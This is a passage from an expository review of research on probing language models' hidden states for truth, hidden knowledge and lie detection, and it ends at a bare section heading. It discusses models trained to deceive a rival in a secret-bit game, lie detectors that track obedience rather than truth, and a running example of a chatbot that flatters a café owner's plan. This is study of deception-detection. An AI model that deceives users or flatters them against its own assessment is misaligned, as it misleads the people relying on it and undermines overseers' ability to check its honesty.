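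### Plausibility, familiarity and difficulty

In the same experiments, probes trained with labels worked well because the labels had no connection with "Banana" or "Shed". But a probe trained with labels could still learn a feature other than truth if that feature matched the labels throughout the training data.

A probe trained to detect truth may also be detecting plausibility. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the text's probability under the largest Llama 2 model. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". To test whether their probes were detecting plausibility, Marks and Tegmark trained a separate probe to tell likely text from unlikely text. It separated true statements from false ones well where truth and probability were positively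 correlated, but did worse than chance on some of the sets where they weren't. The truth probes must therefore have used more than plausibility.

Familiarity is harder to rule out. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can lead a model to say correctly that he studied in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the sentence's subject to the point where the model answers. If this changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they attributed the error to association. Otherwise, they treated it as made without such an association, much like a guess.

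Detectors based on Llama's internal states separated these guesses from correct answers with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93, but for errors of association the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. An overall score can hide this problem, because only 16% of Llama's errors were errors of association. For the best-known subjects, which people probably ask about most, the share was nearly 30%.

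This failure is serious in a fact-checker but less so in a detector of withheld judgements. If a model wrongly judges that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that reads the model's judgement should return "true". In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested whether probes track correctness or the model's judgement by collecting cases in which a model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked the wrong answers that the model endorsed above the right answers that it rejected. They were tracking the model's judgement of the answer, which is closer to what the café owner wants to know.

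A probe can also predict correctness before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states saved after the model had read a question but before it began to reply. These probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. The probes also worked on kinds of factual question absent from their training data. The hidden states may reflect how hard the question is for the model, or whether the model has met the subject before. A probe that detected only difficulty or familiarity would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal scores as answers to a question about Australia's capital.

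The remedy is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, did roughly that. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got almost the same results. Then they replaced the random false statements with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, and the best average accuracy for Llama 2 fell from 83% to 77%. Finally, they had each model answer trivia questions ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged 55% to 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

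That result suggests that much of the earlier success depended on statements that were easy to tell apart. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on altered versions of true and false statements, and also concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. However, a model that gets a question right half the time may not have a settled judgement for a probe to detect, and the trivia test used two small models from 2022 and 2023. Still, judging the café plan is probably more like answering a half-known trivia question than like locating Rome.

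### The answer the task calls for

In most training data for probes, the true answer is also the answer that the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows what can go wrong when a probe trained on such data meets a deceptive model. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite:

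| | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | the task calls for 0 | the task calls for 1 |
| A rival asks | the task calls for 1 | the task calls for 0 |

Suppose researchers train a probe only on the top row. The secret bit and the required answer are the same in both cells, so the labels can't show which one the probe has learned to detect. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. If the probe has learned the required answer and the researchers use it to look for the truth in the bottom row, it will give high scores when the bit is 0 and low scores when the bit is 1, which is backwards.

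Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived the rival every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit in rival conversations. The same scores had an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer. The two AUCs must add up to 1 because the required answer in rival conversations is always the opposite of the secret bit. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations recovered the secret bit with an AUC of 1.000. The bit had therefore been decodable all along, and the first probe's low AUC did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

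The reversal did not happen every time. In two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies still ranked most cases correctly. The result is also limited because the probe trained on both rows had about twice as many examples and, since the prompt stated the bit, may have been reading a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work the bit out from two quantities and a rule, a probe trained on both rows performed at chance in early layers and reached 1.000 in later ones, which counts against simple copying. But the models in that version deceived rivals only some of the time.

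Retraining a probe for each new situation can create a similar illusion, making the model's representation of truth appear to flip. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each instruction had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe, trained only once, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

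The café case could involve the same confusion. Researchers might train a probe on neutral reviews, in which the verdict a plan deserves is also the one the task calls for, and then apply it to a chat in which the owner hopes for praise. If the probe's output is "good", this might mean that the model rates the plan highly, or only that the situation calls for a favourable answer. To tell which, they would need training examples in which they already knew that the model was praising a plan it judged to be bad.

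Some probes are trained to detect the intention to deceive instead of truth. Researchers compare the model's hidden states under an instruction to be honest with those under an instruction to be deceptive, keeping the reply the same. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of training facts each accounted for less than 3%. With the standard wording, the AUC was only 0.374 on one set of tests in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know. The best alternative wording, which described dishonesty under pressure, raised it to 0.697. But the researchers picked that wording after seeing the results, which someone monitoring a chatbot could not do.

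### Role-play and default belief

A language model can speak as a flat-earther as readily as an assistant, so it is not obvious whose beliefs a truth probe should track. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the position its default assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To establish it, they asked the assistant each question five times with random sampling and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They count any statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it suits the character who makes it. They accept that such statements are not clear cases of deception, but a false claim can mislead a user whatever the reason for it.

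Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, some in the assistant's voice and others in the voices of 15 characters who reject established facts. Most existing probes seemed to work well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true reply followed an ordinary prompt and every false one followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could score well by detecting the type of prompt. The researchers therefore placed both true and false replies after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which the true answer broke an instruction. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]".

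| What the probe learned from | AUC, separate prompts | AUC, same character prompt | AUC, true answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
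| Simple facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four rows show existing probes or close adaptations of them. All four scored the wrong sum in the right brackets higher, so they were tracking obedience at least as much as truth. The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, which separates truth from obedience.

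The definition of a default belief works less well for the café than for the shape of the Earth, because it requires that the assistant have no incentive to lie. The café owner suspects that the assistant always has one, namely to please. If asked five times, the default assistant might give praise every time, and that praise would count as its belief under the definition.

### Transfer and steering

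The strongest reply to these criticisms is that they mostly concern the training data. The probe trained with orders to answer wrongly had training examples only about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, yet it worked on astrologers and flat-earthers, with an AUC of at least 0.9 in all three models. Probes trained on both rows of Jayabahu's game recovered the truth where probes trained on one row had reversed it. In both cases the information was in the hidden states, and better examples were enough to extract it. But researchers can only correct for the confusions they have thought of. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when true and false replies followed the same character prompt.

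So if a probe works on topics it wasn't trained on, then truth, or something that accompanied truth in every test, can be decoded from the model's hidden states. To test whether the model also uses that information, researchers steer it by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states, then check whether its answers change.

Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about Spanish words, which they asked the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They measured how far the change moved the model's answers on false statements towards its usual answers on true ones. For example, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE might normally be 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If steering raised the second figure to 0.5, the effect would be (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.79. An effect of 1 would mean that the model treated false statements exactly like true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter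 model, the mean-difference direction from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on the statements about Spanish words. When they instead made true statements look false, the effect was 0.97.

The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about equally well. The invented example at the start of this section shows how this can happen. Adding the mean difference, (2, 0), to the hidden state for "Paris is in Japan" gives (2, 1), which is the state for "Rome is in Italy". The logistic direction, scaled to have the same effect on the probe, is (1, −1). Adding it to the same hidden state gives (1, 0), which the probe classifies as true but which isn't the state for any of the statements.

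Steering does not fully show what a direction represents, either. A direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from likely and unlikely text, without reference to truth, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, and they could not fully explain why. Conversely, Jayabahu found that steering along the direction that recovered the secret bit perfectly made the deceptive Gemma model tell the rival the truth in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. In a version of Gemma that deceived under instructions, the direction that ranked the truth backwards influenced the answers more than the direction that ranked it correctly.

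The café owner's question is also about an opinion, but these probes were trained on factual statements. Marks and Tegmark say their notion of truth does not cover dishonest expressions of opinion, such as "I like that plan".

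## Facts a model can rank correctly but does not state

Facts are easier to study than opinions about café plans because researchers can check the answers. On factual questions, a probe often identifies the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. This can happen for several reasons, most of which do not resemble lying, though some researchers have made that comparison.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

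Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe each were. They put questions with two possible answers to two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and trained probes on the models' hidden states. In one example, the question is whether Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.20, so if we ignore all other tokens, the correct answer gets 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22. The probe gives it about 0.9. (Sting is a singer, and his band was called The Police.)

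Liu and colleagues divided each scale at one third and two thirds, which produces nine combinations:

| Probability the probe gives the correct answer | Model gives it under 1/3 | Model gives it 1/3 to 2/3 | Model gives it over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2/3 | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | confabulation by the model | agreement | heterogeneity |
| Under 1/3 | agreement | confabulation by the probe | probe error |

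When a model confabulates, it confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe's confidence is low, so the probe gives no evidence of a firm internal judgement that the answer contradicts. Heterogeneity means the model is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six tests, which suggests that neither captures all of the information.

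Only the top left cell, where Sting belongs, resembles deception, because the probe is firmly correct while the model firmly asserts the opposite. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks. They consider this pattern necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. A human deceiver also has some idea of what the listener believes, and Liu and colleagues saw no such ability in these models.

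The "deception" cell was nearly empty for two of the three question sets. Only CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, had many cases, and there the probe was also often confidently wrong when the model was right. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, about the same as guessing, while the probe was 71.0% accurate. The model may have handled the format poorly, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could have changed the result. The probe had also learned from labelled examples, while the model had none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on the third set.

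### Choosing among thirty answers

A stronger test is to use the probe to choose between different answers to the same question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They first found that the probe's performance depends on where in the reply it is applied. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", it works best at "Hartford". On trivia questions, the probe's AUC for one Mistral model was 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the answer.

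They then drew 30 answers to each question and kept the one the probe scored highest. These choices were more accurate than the model's usual answers on all three tasks: trivia, mathematics and working out whom a pronoun refers to. A probe that detected only how hard the question was would not have produced this improvement. The gain was negligible on trivia questions that the model mostly got right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave no answer clearly more often than the others.

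Those groups make the probe look somewhat better than it is, because they consist of questions where the model's usual answer tends to be wrong. But this can't explain why accuracy also rose overall. Orgad and colleagues suggest that models favour likely text over true text because training rewards them for predicting what comes next.

They also found that a probe trained on one task seldom beat the model's own output probabilities on a task that required a different skill. They conclude that models represent truth in several ways, each tied to particular skills. A probe that can pick the right capital city may therefore be of little use for finding the model's judgement of a café.

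The advantage of hidden states extends beyond trivia and small models. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) compared models' written estimates of economic statistics with estimates from a linear formula fitted to their hidden states. With only a few dozen labelled examples, the formula was often more accurate, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

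### A score for knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a precise definition. They start with a question, a set of plausible answers and any method of scoring those answers with the model. Every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one, and the model's knowledge of the fact, under that scoring method, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

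A tie counts as a failure. K is similar to the AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question. If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge.

An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to output tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

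Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, because they could not test every possible one. The first is the probability of the model producing the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This penalizes long answers, because each extra token lowers the product. The second corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The third is the probability that the model picks "correct" over "incorrect" when shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

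The internal score came from a linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on 2,000 other questions the model had answered correctly. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong answer the model had also produced, so the probe had to learn to tell apart two answers to the same question.

The test used about 1,700 questions for each of three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). The questions asked whom someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess, unlike capital cities, of which there are only about 200. Each model gave its most likely answer and then 1,000 randomly sampled answers, and a larger model from another family marked them. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among them, so the researchers added it.

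### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidates and their scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Adjusted for length | Model asked to verify | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
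| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. The model gives "Volvo" a higher probability than every incorrect answer except "BMW", so three of those pairs are ranked correctly. "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability and adds none, so K is 3/8. After the adjustment for length, "BMW Group" also ranks narrowly above "Volvo", and K falls to 2/8.

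Verification does better, scoring 5/8. It ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two wrong answers. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 8/8. In 1,000 draws, Gemma sometimes produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

A perfect K shows only that the probe scored the right answers above the wrong ones. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so a threshold of 0.5 would have classified all six candidates as wrong.

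### How much the three models knew

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that differences in training or design explain this, but they did not test it.

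Verification was the best external score in every case, and it is the main reason for Llama's small gap. A model can recognise an answer that it is unlikely to produce, so users can get some of the information missing from the first answer by asking a different question. Villuri and colleagues argue from tests against stronger output-based scores that such knowledge is not hidden at all.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 draws. Gekhman and colleagues also applied a stricter test, requiring that no correct answer appear in any wording and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 0.01. On average, 7.2% of questions still qualified. The model might still be able to produce these answers, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000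 draws, but someone using the model normally would be unlikely to see them.

Luck is unlikely to explain these cases. For the questions about marriages, the models produced more than 200 different wrong answers per question on average, so a random score would rarely put the right one first. The probe also can't simply have learned which answers the model was likely to give, because it would then have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom. However, the added correct answers came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model. That difference might have helped the probe, for instance if it favoured the names of real people over invented ones.

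The hidden knowledge was hard to exploit in practice. The models' most likely answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose from the 1,000 draws raised this only to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing from the draws, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, so most of its potential improvement depended on answers that the models had not produced. But a perfect judge choosing only from the 1,000 draws would have reached 44.3%, so the probe also missed many correct answers that the models did produce.

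The study covered only small models and used one wording of each question. It did not check whether a model that ranked "Volvo Buses" first also got related facts right, such as that the B58 is a bus. Without such checks, it is hard to say whether the probe found something like a belief or only an association between two names.

### Information that does not govern behaviour

A model's hidden states can also contain information that should change what it does but apparently doesn't. A 2026 experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 with no known answer, such as predictions about the future. A probe of the model's hidden states separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

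The model also declined about 27% of the answerable questions, so it was no more likely to decline a question when it was unanswerable. In the model's hidden states, the unanswerable questions it answered looked slightly more unanswerable than the ones it declined. The property that the probe detected does not seem to be what made the model decline.

This does not prove that the model recognised the questions as unanswerable and bluffed. The answerable questions came from quizzes, while many of the others were hypothetical or matters of opinion. A probe could learn to tell these types apart without detecting answerability. Answering a question of opinion also isn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody edited the hidden states to see whether the model would then decline more often.

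Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, intervened on a model in a medical setting, where a gap between what it can rank and what it states could be dangerous. They gave 400 descriptions or messages from patients to Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 involved a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. A probe separated the hazards from the harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%).

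The researchers then tried to make models act on the information. Amplifying 20 of Qwen's internal features associated with hazards changed none of the classified outcomes. They also took the difference between Qwen's average hidden states for hazards it had caught and for hazards it had missed, and added it to the hidden states as the model replied. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made Qwen miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. A similar edit at a nearby layer corrected 16 misses and lost 5 correct detections. A second model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that researchers can adjust. Changing the concepts related to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than changing concepts at random.

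Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its actions. They subtracted the share of hazards the model flagged (45%) from an AUC (98%), but the two aren't directly comparable, because an AUC can be close to 100% even when a model flags few hazards. The 45% is also too low. The researchers searched replies for keywords to identify flagged hazards, and their list could miss urgent advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead of "call your doctor". With a better method, the share flagged rose to 73%.

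The AUC may also exaggerate what the model had worked out. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only where a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. Probes at the third of Qwen's 28 layers also did almost as well (0.954) as those at the best layer, which suggests that much of the information was in the wording of the messages. The probe may have separated the cases by words such as "overdose", without the model having made any medical judgement.

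Even so, Qwen missed more than a quarter of the hazards under the more generous count, and the edits corrected only a minority of the misses. If Qwen had formed a complete verdict and a single component had blocked it, a well-aimed edit should have corrected more of them. Either Qwen had no verdict in a usable form, or the researchers did not find what was blocking it.

### Failure to retrieve and refusal to tell

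A model withholds a judgement only if it could have stated it. The model apparently could not state the answers that never appeared in 1,000 draws, so they are probably not examples of withholding. The draws alone cannot settle this, because a model that firmly suppressed an answer would never produce it either. Testing what makes the model produce the answer is more informative.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took models that can answer with or without written reasoning and asked them simple factual questions that need no working out. Reasoning still helped, and it produced correct answers that the models hardly ever reached without it, even in 100 attempts. The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from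 45.7% to 55.4% on another, which used the same four question types as *Inside-Out*. Writing the phrase only once helped less.

Meaningless filler gives a model more computation before it answers, but no reason to be more candid. We would therefore not expect filler to help if the model had been withholding the answer, but it could help if the model needed more steps to find it.

Real reasoning worked better than filler, partly because it brought up related facts. When the researchers gave the model a short list of those facts, leaving out any that gave away the answer, it got most of the benefit without reasoning. People similarly try to recall a name by thinking of where they last heard it.

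Larger models often fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to where the fact appears and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34% when asked out of context. The comparison is a little unfair because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but counted as recalled only if the model answered four different questions correctly.

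The models' failures to recall facts reflected how they had probably learned them. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones. Most models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the information in the article. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first show, but not which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. Reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice. When models built for reasoning used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored.

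Models have trouble with obscure bands and reversed questions, which a motive to conceal would not explain. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not recall what they know as well as they could by default, and that further training with rewards for correct answers helps.

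Refusal should leave different evidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's hidden states must encode its decision to decline a question, because declining is something the model itself does. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. If a model is withholding an answer, it should give that answer once researchers remove whatever blocks it, or once the model no longer benefits from withholding it.

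The café owner's case could involve either problem. The model can read the rent in the plan, but it has to recall that few cafés survive when rent takes 40% of their takings. A request for brutal honesty might remove a reason to hold back. It might also prompt the model to consider why cafés fail, and so help it recall something it hadn't used when it wrote the praise.

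## How much of the gap is already visible in the model's output

How much a probe seems to reveal depends on what researchers compare it with. The user sees a single answer, but the model's output probabilities can separate good claims from bad ones even when every answer is the same. In *Inside-Out*, a probe beat three scores based on output probabilities. Later studies with stronger comparisons have mostly found smaller gaps.

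### A verdict on the wrong side of the threshold

The clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems when Villuri and colleagues asked it for one-word answers. Each false conclusion differed from a true one by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed "not". The researchers trained a probe on 29 of 30 logical structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30. The probe's AUC was 0.964.

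The margin between the two answers, the YES logit minus the NO logit, can be measured without a probe because the model computes both logits anyway. This margin was above zero for every problem, so the most likely answer was always YES. But it was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. Most of what the probe found was therefore also present in the output probabilities.

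Four invented conclusions show how this can happen:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.3 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3.0 | YES | 0.7 | YES |
| B | yes | 2.4 | YES | 0.1 | YES |
| C | no | 2.2 | YES | −0.1 | NO |
| D | no | 1.6 | YES | −0.7 | NO |

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it wrongly accepts both invalid conclusions. Yet both valid conclusions have larger margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1. The margins average 2.3, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.5. Their average is therefore 2.3 / 0.5 = 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, the same offset Villuri and colleagues measured in the real model. Subtracting 2.3 from every margin corrects both mistakes without changing the order.

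In the real data, the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlapped, so no threshold could correct every answer. A single new threshold, chosen using 29 structures and applied to the thirtieth, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well but required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margins still ranked the problems in a similar order, so the examples seem to have moved the threshold more than they improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, perhaps because it added computation.

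Larger models had less to correct:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy after correcting the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01. The largest model answered worse than the middle one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The correction avoids that problem because it uses the logits directly.

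The offset resembles the earlier example in which a negative verdict lowered a margin by 2 and a tendency to please raised it by 5. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, an invalid conclusion lowered the margin, but a push towards YES outweighed this effect. The model could also state its verdict when the prompt contained examples. However, the push was the same for valid and invalid conclusions, and its size varied with the wording of the prompt. It also did not come from training the model to please people, because the version from before post-training already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset at that stage.

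A chatbot that praises every café plan might have a similar offset. Researchers could test this by asking it for a YES or NO on many plans of known quality. If it answered YES every time, but by a smaller margin over NO for the weak plans, its assessment would be visible in its output probabilities. The café owner would not see it, because the chatbot shows only the answer.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

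Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers carry no information:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | Nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

"Concealed" here means only that a probe can decode a verdict that the output doesn't reflect. It doesn't imply a motive. Under this scheme, most of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's gap on the logic problems was miscalibration, and a small part was concealed.

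Some false conclusions in the logic problems sound implausible on their own, and a probe still had an AUC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. They therefore built a second task in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is right. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone didn't show whether it was right. A probe given only the position scored 0.500, no better than chance.

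The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was almost no verdict to detect. For paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was only 0.59, but the probe's was 0.70. This gap of about 0.12 is larger than any on the logic problems. It appeared where the model had apparently worked out only part of the answer, which may also be what usually happens when it assesses a business plan.

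Correcting the threshold cannot fix every failure of the margin. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. In one test, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards. The model had evidently assessed the conclusions but attached its assessments to the wrong letters. With ordinary answer words, however, the offset explained most of the differences in accuracy. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

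### Clues in the written text

Longer answers can contain clues in their wording that one-word answers can't, so a probe's success on them may reflect something any reader could notice. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and used two larger models to grade them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier based on ten visible features, such as the answer's length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. With more lenient grading, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so correctness was easy to judge from the form of the answer.

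The grading method also affected the results. A keyword check marked 15.7% of the answers correct, while stricter grading by models marked only 5.5% correct. Because the keyword check partly depended on an answer's surface form, anything that reflected that form appeared to predict correctness. Experiments of this type therefore cannot establish that hidden states contain extra information, though these results do not rule it out. The objection is weaker for short answers such as "Volvo Buses", which have little form to judge.

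Signs of whether an answer will be correct can also appear before the model gives it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times. A probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic questions predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens. Part of this 0.243 advantage may have come from detecting hard questions rather than from a hidden assessment of the answer.

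Kirin generated 1,164 new questions and combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof. This combination had an AUC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Using everything together gave 0.734. Adding the hidden states raised the AUC by about 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. The comparison was somewhat harsh on the hidden states, because one of the six facts was which option was correct, and nobody would know that about a new question.

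Difficulty could not explain all of the probe's success, though. When the model gave a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. The probe also did much better on pairs in which the wrong answer came earlier (76%) than on the others (52%). It may have been detecting reasoning that was rushing to a conclusion, which was also visible in the text.

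### Reading one model to predict another

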